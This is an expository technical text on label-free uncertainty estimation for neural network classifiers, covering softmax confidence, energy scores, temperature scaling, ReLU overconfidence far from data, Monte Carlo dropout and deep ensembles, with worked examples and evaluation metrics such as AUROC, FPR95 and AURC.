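# Label-free uncertainty estimation for neural networks: representation-space measures and label-space confidence

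## What is measured, and where in the network it is read

Uncertainty estimation attaches a number to a model's output to indicate how far to trust it. For a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as one that names the animal in a photograph, a high uncertainty score is a reason to withhold the answer or pass the photograph to a person. The score is needed because the network returns a class for every input, including pictures of things outside its list of classes, and because in ordinary use nobody has the correct answer, called the label. A score is label-free if it needs no label for the input it rates, although labels may still have been used to train the network, build the score or choose a cut-off.

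### Encoder and head

A classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an input x into a vector of D numbers, φ(x), called its representation or feature vector. The head turns that vector into one raw score per class, the logits. In most image classifiers the head is a single linear layer, so the logits are z = Wφ(x) + b, where the matrix W has one row per class and b is a vector of constants. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which yields positive numbers that sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline confidence score.

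A score can be computed from the representation φ(x) before the head or from the outputs after it. Label-space measures, such as MSP and disagreement between several networks, use the predicted labels or their probabilities. Representation-space measures use the position of φ(x) relative to the representations of other inputs, usually a stored reference set of training examples. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 published detectors. Five use the logits alone, ten use the features, and the other six either alter the features or weights before computing a logit score or combine features with logits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes logits as reflecting doubt about which of the known classes to assign, and features as reflecting distance from the training examples.

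### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per input, and two equally common classes, A and B, form round clouds in that plane. The clouds are unit Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction) centred on (2,0) and (−2,0). The logarithm of the odds of A against B is then half the difference between the squared distances to the two centres:

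½[(x₁ + 2)² + x₂²] − ½[(x₁ − 2)² + x₂²] = 4x₁

The second coordinate cancels, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−4x₁)).

| Representation | Probability of the likelier class | Distance to the nearest centre | Share of a class's own points lying farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 0.9997 | 0 | 100% |
| (2,8) | 0.9997 | 8 | about 1 in 80 trillion |
| (0,0) | 0.5 | 2 | 13.5% |
| (4,0) | 0.9999999 | 2 | 13.5% |

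A circle of radius 2.45 around a centre contains 95% of that class. The point (0,0) lies inside both circles and (2,8) lies far outside them, yet the class probability at (2,8) is the same as at the centre of A. These probabilities are exact, so better training would not make them carry information about familiarity. Distance to the nearest centre, in turn, does not measure how ambiguous the class is. It is the same at (0,0) and (4,0), although the two classes are equally likely at (0,0) and one is almost certain at (4,0).

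A head that computes these odds has logits 2x₁ and −2x₁, so W multiplies the second coordinate by zero. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) derives a more general version of this effect. MSP compresses all the features into one number, so near any given input it changes, to first order, only with movement along a single direction. In ViT-B/16, a common image network with 768 features, the other 767 directions have no first-order effect on MSP. The result is local, because the direction differs from input to input, and it does not establish that the other directions hold anything useful.

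The example also assumes that an unfamiliar input's representation will be far from those of familiar inputs. Training a network to separate A from B doesn't guarantee this. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' representations largely overlapped those of the cats, a problem called feature collapse. The probability that a distance score ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random picture from the known classes (its AUROC) was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

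### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Half the inputs at (0,0) belong to class A and half to class B. A learner with unlimited data would learn that split but still could not tell which class a given input there belongs to. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, dice. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from a lack of data, and more data reduces it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, offers a helpful test: anyone who knew the true class probabilities at an input would have no epistemic uncertainty there, however evenly those probabilities split.

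Taken strictly, that test implies that epistemic uncertainty is zero at (2,8), even though almost no input from either class will fall near it, because the example specifies both Gaussians and the class probabilities are therefore known there too. A real network has to estimate the boundary from samples, none of which lie near (2,8), so its 0.9997 is an extrapolation. How uncertain that extrapolation is depends on the models under consideration. If only straight boundaries are allowed, enough samples around the two centres will determine the answer at (2,8) to any desired precision.

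Li and colleagues base an objection on this. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian learner (one that keeps a probability distribution over possible models) becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this on a head for three classes, airplane, dog and truck, with an approximate distribution over its weights. As the training data grew, the distribution contracted and the head got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of an ordinary head with fixed weights. Epistemic uncertainty about the label therefore differs from unfamiliarity, though the two often rise together when data are scarce.

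The boundary between the two kinds also depends on how the problem is described. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that full knowledge of the coin's physical state would make the outcome partly predictable. In the plane, a third measurement that separated A from B could remove the ambiguity at (0,0). Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treat the decomposition as a modelling convention. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and call existing usage incoherent, because different papers have defined epistemic uncertainty by density, by information gain and by variance. A score called "epistemic" may be any of these, so it is safer to check the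 formula.

### Three targets

An uncertainty score needs a target to predict as well as a formula. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, distinguished two targets. In error detection, wrong predictions should receive higher uncertainty than correct ones. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, inputs from outside the training distribution should receive higher uncertainty than inputs from within it. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, add a third target, representation reliability, which is whether later tasks that use an input's representation will handle that input correctly.

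Errors and unfamiliar inputs only partly overlap. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) illustrates this with a classifier for apes and bears. An ape from a breed absent from the training pictures is unfamiliar, but the classifier may still get it right. It may also get an ordinary bear wrong. Changing the classifier can change which predictions are errors, but not which inputs are outliers. In the plane, an error detector should rank (0,0) near the top, since half the predictions there are wrong, and an OOD detector should rank it near the bottom. An OOD detector should rank (2,8) at the top, but its rank for error detection depends on what the input is. If it shows something other than A or B, every available answer is wrong.

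Both points have counterparts in real photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and many of them contain objects from several classes. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are unusually uncertain about these pictures, even though they are in-distribution. Label-space scores separated them from pictures outside the 1,000 classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same scores did about as well as chance on photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, because the classifier was as uncertain about them as about familiar pictures.

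The choice of target can also change which method looks best. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty methods on one type of ImageNet classifier in the benchmark for their software package, *probly*. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at choosing which predictions to withhold, but several methods, including an ensemble of separately trained networks, were clearly better at detecting images far from the training data.

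An input can differ from the training data by belonging to a new class (semantic shift), or by looking different or coming from a different source while its class stays the same (covariate shift). *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a graph, such as a molecular structure, that belongs to a known class but comes from a new domain. The graph is in-distribution if the goal is to detect new classes but OOD if the goal is to detect new sources, so no score can be right about it under both definitions.

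### Where labels enter

Labels can enter a supposedly label-free method at four points: training the encoder, fitting the score, setting the threshold and evaluating the result.

Training a classifier ordinarily requires a class label for every example, and those labels shape the encoder as well as the head. An encoder can also learn without labels. Cai and colleagues, for example, describe detectors that learn their representations from unlabelled graphs.

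Fitting varies more from one score to another. MSP needs no fitting once the classifier exists. Distance to the nearest class centre needs class labels to determine which points to average. Without labels, a single Gaussian fitted to all the points in the example would be centred at (0,0), so the most ambiguous point on the line between the classes would be treated as the most typical input. Distance to the nearest stored example avoids this problem without using class labels. Shin and Kim's detector is "training-free" in that it leaves the network unchanged, but building it requires labels at several steps. It keeps only the training examples that the network classified correctly, groups them by class, and tunes the weight between distance and MSP on labelled validation pictures. Scoring a new picture then requires no label.

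A measure can also depend, less visibly, on knowledge of which inputs are OOD. Li and colleagues restricted a distance score to the feature directions that worked best against a particular OOD collection. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions that suited one collection made detection worse on others. Results are therefore unlikely to hold on other collections if features or settings were selected using the same OOD examples as the test.

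The data needed to set a threshold depend on what the threshold is meant to ensure. Accepting 95% of familiar inputs requires only a sample of inputs known to be familiar, but keeping errors below 1% of accepted predictions requires a sample of inputs whose correct answers are known.

Evaluation always needs labels of some kind, and these can be wrong. An earlier re-annotation of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined them all and found that 655 showed an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes, 962 showed a valid class, and 980 remained undecidable. One of the 655 was a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". If a detector correctly flags the barb as unfamiliar, a benchmark that uses the original label records a false alarm.

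### AUROC, FPR95 and the risk-coverage curve

Suppose five predictions have MSP values of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and those at 0.90 and 0.60 are wrong. There are six ways to pair a wrong prediction with a right one. The error at 0.60 has lower confidence than all three right predictions, and the error at 0.90 has lower confidence than those at 0.99 and 0.95 but not the one at 0.80. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, so the AUROC for error detection is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. For OOD detection, each pair consists of one unfamiliar and one familiar input, and the arithmetic is the same.

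Detection depends only on how the scores rank inputs, so a score can be misleading as a probability and still work as a detector. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

In the two-class plane, the better measure depends on what is being detected. Suppose unfamiliar inputs form a third unit Gaussian centred at (2,8). Their first coordinates are distributed like those of class A, so MSP separates them from familiar inputs with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while distance to the nearest centre has an AUROC of almost 1. On familiar inputs alone, the best possible classifier is wrong 2.3% of the time. MSP detects those errors with an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with about 0.8 for distance. Distance still helps here because errors occur near the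 boundary, which is some way from both centres.

FPR95 evaluates a detector at a single threshold. In the usual convention, which Rozumnyi and colleagues follow, that threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. For example, if the threshold accepts 95 of 100 in-distribution inputs and 10 of 40 OOD inputs, FPR95 is 25%. Lower is better. An uninformative score has an FPR95 of 95% rather than 50%, and MSP also has an FPR95 of 95% against the third Gaussian.

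Some papers define FPR95 the other way round, so their figures are not comparable with those from the first definition. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) sets the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and reports the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, also fixes the share of anomalies caught. In the case above, catching 38 of the 40 unfamiliar inputs might require flagging 30 of the 100 familiar ones, which would give the same detector an FPR95 of 30%.

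The risk-coverage curve suits a system that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Accepting the five predictions above one at a time, from most to least confident, gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 at coverages of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average of these risks, 0.20, approximates the area under the curve (AURC). A lower AURC is better. In the plane, answering only where |x₁| exceeds 1 reduces coverage to 84% and risk from 2.3% to 0.16%.

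Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC to AUROC for error detection because some methods alter the classifier, and therefore which predictions are wrong. Suppose a change in training made the prediction with confidence 0.80 wrong but left every confidence value the same. Accuracy would fall from 60% to 40%, yet AUROC would rise from 0.83 to a perfect 1, because all the errors would now rank below all the correct predictions. AURC would worsen from 0.20 to 0.29.

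AURC mixes the classifier's accuracy with the quality of the ranking. To measure the ranking alone, Shin and Kim subtract the area that a perfect ordering of the same predictions would give. For the original five, that area is 0.13, which leaves an excess of 0.07.

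## Softmax confidence and dropout

All the scores in this section are computed from the head's outputs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), entropy and energy need one pass through an ordinary classifier. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles produce several predictions for the same input, so they can also measure how much those predictions disagree.

### MSP, entropy and energy

For K classes with logits z₁, …, z_K and softmax probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the three single-pass scores are:

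MSP = max_k p_k

Entropy: H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Energy: E = −log Σ_k e^(z_k)

High MSP indicates confidence, whereas high entropy or high energy indicates uncertainty. Entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when all K classes are equally likely. Unlike MSP, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

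Unlike MSP and entropy, energy changes when the same constant is added to every logit. Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, so MSP and entropy are the same for both inputs, but their energies are −2.41 and −12.41. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that log MSP = E + max_k z_k. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, and these two tendencies partly cancel in MSP.

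In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave an MSP of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a house number from another collection, SVHN. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six unfamiliar collections, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six collections, textures and house numbers. Most of the improvement was therefore at the single threshold used for FPR95.

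Liu and colleagues also argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of training examples. But training does not fully determine the energy. The usual classification loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. It depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit of an input changes its energy but not its loss.

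In the two-class plane from the previous section, a head with logits 2x₁ and −2x₁ has an energy of −4 at the centre of either class. A head with logits 4x₁ and 0 gives the same class probabilities as the first head everywhere, but its energy is −8 at the centre of A and almost 0 at the centre of B, so a typical member of B looks unfamiliar. Both heads ignore the second coordinate, so each gives (2,8) the same energy as (2,0).

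*TriScore* (2026) describes a similar bias in trained classifiers, where some classes receive systematically larger logits on familiar data. To correct it, the method subtracts the average logits, estimated on familiar data, before computing the energy. This removes a constant offset but would not repair the second head above, whose two logits already average zero over the two classes. *TriScore* still rates energy above MSP in many large-scale settings.

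### The 2017 baseline

MSP became the standard baseline through Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 ICLR paper. They trained ordinary classifiers, computed MSP on test data, and measured how well it separated correct predictions from incorrect ones and test data from other data. They did not fit anything to examples of errors or unfamiliar inputs.

| Test data | Error rate of the classifier | AUROC for detecting errors | Average MSP of wrong predictions |
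|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |

Softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 was misleading as an absolute value but ranked predictions well, as with the random noise described earlier. Wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%, but correct predictions usually had higher confidence.

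In out-of-distribution detection, maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, and handwritten digits from printed letters with 0.85. It did worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, MSP separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but from words in blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, with only 0.61. The tagger's average confidence on the blog words was 93%.

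Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution. This equals log K − H, so it ranks inputs exactly as the entropy H does, and its results closely tracked those of MSP.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between the two. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

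Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated. Their explanation is that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities were overfitting.

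Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and MSP drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The predicted class stays the same because the division preserves the order of the logits. To choose T, one freezes the network and minimises the average of −log p_y on held-out examples, which requires their correct labels.

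Adjusting a single parameter, the temperature, reduced the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. It made no useful difference on a collection of Reuters news stories, where ECE was already below 1%. Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution, so their results do not show that the same temperature would correct confidence on unfamiliar images.

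With more than two classes, temperature can also change which inputs look most uncertain. With two classes, the ranking stays the same because MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits. For example, three-class logits of (10, 8, 8) have a higher MSP than logits of (10, 9, 0) at T = 1 (0.79 against 0.73), but a lower one at T = 10 (0.38 against 0.44). The order reverses because the third class's large gap from the top logit in (10, 9, 0) has more effect on MSP at a high temperature.

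As the temperature T grows, the ranking by MSP approaches a ranking by the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose this average gap as a score, called LogitGap, in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They observed that familiar pictures tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones. Logits of very unlikely classes mostly add noise, so their refined version uses only the top N logits. They choose N using at most 100 familiar examples and artificial outliers made from them.

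MaxLogit, a still simpler score, is the largest logit. Liang and colleagues, who work mainly with CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, describe softmax scores as generally better than MaxLogit. But *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), a benchmark paper, cites earlier large-scale tests in which MaxLogit consistently beat MSP. The best way to summarise the logits appears to depend on the model that produced them.

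### Confidence far from the training data

A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a network built from such units arbitrarily confident.

The proof uses the fact that the network is piecewise affine. For a fixed choice of which units are positive and which are zero, each layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network. The input space therefore divides into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region the logits are z = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed for that region.

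Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the scaled input eventually stays in one of them.

In that last region, the logit for class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class, so the logit is linear in α with slope v_k·x. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, the class with the largest slope leads every other class by a margin that grows without limit as α increases, and its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, in a two-class network with slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the gap between the logits is 0.2α, which gives a confidence of 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50.

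The theorem requires that no region's V contain two identical rows, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak for a normally trained network. Temperature scaling does not prevent the problem. With T = 2, the confidence still reaches 0.99995, but at α = 100. Entropy goes to zero along the same line. Energy also fails when the largest slope is positive, because it falls steadily and makes the input look more and more familiar.

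This behaviour is specific to the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink as the input moves away from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so the probability of each class approaches 1/K.

The theorem does not apply directly to valid images, because pixels have a limited range. The paper therefore measures how far images of random noise must be scaled before confidence reaches 99.9%. The median scaling factor α was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Overconfidence on noise does not depend on impossible pixel values. After the scaled pixels were clipped to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%, depending on the classifier.

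Training can reduce overconfidence within the range of valid images. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the version with the highest confidence, and trained the network to make uniform predictions on those versions. For CIFAR-10, the share of overconfident images in the valid range fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, with no loss of accuracy. The median α rose to 45.3 but remained finite, as the theorem implies.

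### Why softmax confidence still works on common benchmarks

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) points out that MSP is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is surprising if confidence grows without limit away from the data. MSP achieves AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 across common image benchmarks, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. The paper attributes MSP's performance to two effects of ordinary training.

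One effect comes from the head, where each class has a weight vector w_k, the corresponding row of W. In trained networks these vectors have similar lengths and are spread almost evenly, which leaves a relatively large region of low confidence between the classes. To test whether this arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues froze the head's weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of a small network on three classes of digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but the AUROC for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing was high only when the vectors were evenly spread or were trained with the rest of the network.

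The other effect comes from the encoder, which filters for the features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of these features or unusual combinations of them. Ignoring the bias term, the logit for class k is ‖w_k‖ ‖φ(x)‖ cos θ_k, where ‖φ(x)‖ is the length of the representation and θ_k is its angle to the class's weight vector w_k. Having fewer features makes the representation shorter, and unusual combinations turn it away from every class's weight vector.

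With evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, and a simplifying assumption about the angles to the losing classes, Pearce and colleagues obtain:

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−s)), where s = ‖φ(x)‖ (cos θ + 1/(K − 1))

Here θ is the angle to the closest class vector. With ten classes, a representation of length 10 that points along a class vector has an MSP of 0.9999, while one of length 3 with cos θ = 0.6 has an MSP of 0.48.

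They tested the filtering account by brute force. After training a network on black-and-white digits of 9 × 9 pixels, they generated about 100 million random images of that size and collected those with the highest confidence for each class. These images were noisy but contained recognisable elements of the corresponding digits.

The formula also helps reconcile this account with the theorem. Multiplying an input by a large number lengthens its representation, which raises MSP. Pearce and colleagues argue that low-dimensional diagrams make such magnified inputs look like typical outliers, whereas an unfamiliar photograph is seldom a brighter copy of a familiar one. The results of Hein and colleagues fit this reading. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 test images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85. When they adjusted noise images to maximise confidence, AUROC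 fell to 0.035, far below chance. MSP is thus reasonably good at detecting unfamiliar pictures but very poor at detecting inputs optimised to produce high confidence.

The head may not be the main cause of MSP's failures on ordinary images. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.926 for a density estimate in the representation space. They attributed the 0.042 difference to the head, because some unfamiliar inputs fall in high-confidence regions and some familiar inputs are ambiguous. They attributed the remaining 0.074 between the density estimate's score and a perfect AUROC of 1 to feature collapse, but any inaccuracy in the density estimate would inflate that figure.

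Networks first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to other tasks did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.99 for MSP alone. These tests used different datasets, including satellite images, pets and flowers, so they do not isolate the effect of the earlier training. In both experiments, the unfamiliar images came from datasets unrelated to the training data, and the authors caution that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data.

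### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Normally one switches it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on to measure uncertainty. The procedure, known as Monte Carlo dropout, is as follows:

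1. Train the classifier with dropout in one or more layers.
2. Run the same input through the trained network several times, dropping a new random set of units on each pass.
3. Average the softmax outputs, and predict the class with the highest average.
4. Compute an uncertainty score from the average and from the spread of the individual outputs.

The theoretical argument is that each random set of dropped units amounts to a sample of the network's weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximately fits a distribution over weights to the one that Bayes' rule would give for a related model, a deep Gaussian process. Each forward pass with dropout then samples from this fitted distribution, which may not be close to the exact one. Gillis and Trappenberg note in their survey that computationally intensive reference calculations have confirmed that approximations requiring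 less computation often differ substantially from the true distribution.

Gal and Ghahramani trained a digit classifier with a dropout probability of 0.5 before its last layer. They showed it a handwritten 1 rotated to twelve successive angles and ran 100 passes on each image. The network predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. On the two images classified as 5, the softmax outputs of individual passes varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass could have given either image a very high confidence.

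The method's uncertainty also depends on choices that have little to do with the data, such as the activation function. When networks extrapolated a series of carbon dioxide measurements into the future, uncertainty kept growing with ReLU units but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose outputs level off.

The passes multiply the computation needed for a prediction, although they can run in parallel, and the authors obtained reasonable estimates with as few as ten. Placing dropout only before the last layer takes less computation, because the earlier layers need to run only once. But dropout there cannot detect feature collapse, because two inputs with the same vector at that point have the same distribution of outputs.

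### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of the networks' softmax outputs. Researchers had already used ensembles to improve accuracy when *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the approach as a way to estimate uncertainty, with tests that extended to ImageNet. The method also uses a proper scoring rule as the training loss, which rewards a network for reporting the true probabilities, and can include training on slightly perturbed inputs.

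The members of an ensemble can differ more than the passes of a dropout network, because all dropout passes use subsets of one set of trained weights, while separate training runs can end in different solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the strongest uncertainty estimates to this diversity between solutions. Each member also has its own encoder, so two inputs that overlap in one member's representation may be separate in another's.

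An ensemble requires training, storing and running every member. Some variants reduce this work, but their members are less independent. A snapshot ensemble saves one network at several points of a single training run, and a last-layer ensemble gives one shared encoder several heads. Like dropout before the last layer, a last-layer ensemble misses uncertainty in the encoder, because all the heads receive the same representation.

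In the two-class plane, disagreement between heads can reveal an input that a single head misses. Suppose two trained heads have slightly tilted boundaries, with log-odds of 4x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ − x₂. At the centre of A, (2,0), both give A a probability of 0.9997. At (2,8) the log-odds are 16 and 0, so one head is almost certain of A and the other gives it a probability of 0.5. The training data determine the boundary well near the two classes but leave its tilt less certain, and a small tilt changes the log-odds more the farther out the input lies. More training data would reduce the tilts and therefore the disagreement.

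### Splitting predictive entropy

Suppose M dropout passes or ensemble members give the softmax vectors p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾, with average p̄. The usual way to separate disagreement from shared doubt is:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + I

The left side is the total entropy, the entropy of the average prediction. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average entropy of the individual predictions. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of dropout pass or ensemble member. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the predictions are identical. Researchers conventionally read expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

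| Individual predictions | Average prediction | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, so the MSP and entropy computed from it are the same for both. Every pass in the first row gives the classes equal probability, while each pass in the second gives nearly all the probability to one class, and that class varies between passes. For the tilted heads above, mutual information is 0 at (0,0), where both heads give probabilities of one half, and 0.216 at (2,8).

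The third row shows the limitation. Unanimous, confident predictions have almost no uncertainty of either kind, whether the training data support them or the members merely extrapolate in the same way. The theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to each ReLU member separately. Far enough along almost any line from the origin, every member assigns nearly all its probability to some class, and expected entropy approaches zero. The remaining uncertainty then depends on whether the members predict the same class. Mutual information approaches 0.693, the largest possible value for two classes, if ten members split evenly between two classes, and zero if all ten predict the same one.

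A larger share of epistemic uncertainty does not always make mutual information the better score. Hofman and colleagues compared mutual information with total uncertainty in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label next. Total uncertainty consistently did better on tabular data, even though epistemic uncertainty should in theory suit this task best, since it is the part that new labels can reduce. The researchers suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where extra labels are useful.

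### Dropout and ensembles under distribution shift

Comparisons have favoured ensembles over Monte Carlo dropout from the start. In their review of earlier work, Ray and Srivastava report that ensembles significantly outperformed dropout on out-of-distribution examples in the original experiments. They also report that Zhang and colleagues (2019) traced poor calibration in dropout to a lack of diversity among the sampled networks, and that Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) found ensembles best at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in a comparison that included dropout.

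In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty quality. They also place several single-network methods based on distance or density in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and these methods require much less computation. Hofman and colleagues found that ensembles did better than a single network on images far from the training data, which supports the rating for ensembles.

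Part of an ensemble's advantage comes from better predictions rather than better uncertainty. In Hofman and colleagues' active-learning tests on CIFAR-10, ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples did as well as a single network that chose its examples by uncertainty. Someone who compared only final performance would wrongly attribute the ensemble's whole gain to its uncertainty score.

Ray and Srivastava recently tested dropout, temperature scaling, energy and other methods on familiar, corrupted and unfamiliar images, but their itemised list of baselines omits deep ensembles, so their benchmark cannot settle how ensembles compare with these methods. The baselines had calibration errors between 4.4% and 10.2%, compared with 1.0% for their own method. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling brought the error below 1% for most of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested. This difference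 suggests that the methods' results depend heavily on the network and the training recipe.

### What the scores require

These scores are all label-free, but they need a classification head, which is ordinarily trained on labelled data. An encoder alone produces no logits, so MSP, entropy and energy can't be computed from it. CLIP is a partial exception. It compares an image with the written class names, so the scores need a list of classes but no labelled images.

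MSP, entropy and energy need only the trained classifier. Temperature scaling also needs a labelled validation set from the familiar distribution. Liu and colleagues describe an optional second round of training that widens the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. It reduced average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, but it needs a large collection of unfamiliar images, which don't have to be labelled.

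Monte Carlo dropout works with an existing network only if that network was trained with dropout. Software can insert dropout layers into any classifier, but if the network was trained without dropout, the changes in its output may reflect the damage from missing units more than uncertainty about the input. A deep ensemble doesn't need dropout layers, but it requires either the labelled training data or several networks already trained on the same classes, so it is not an option for someone who has only one finished model.

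## Gaussian and nearest-neighbour distance

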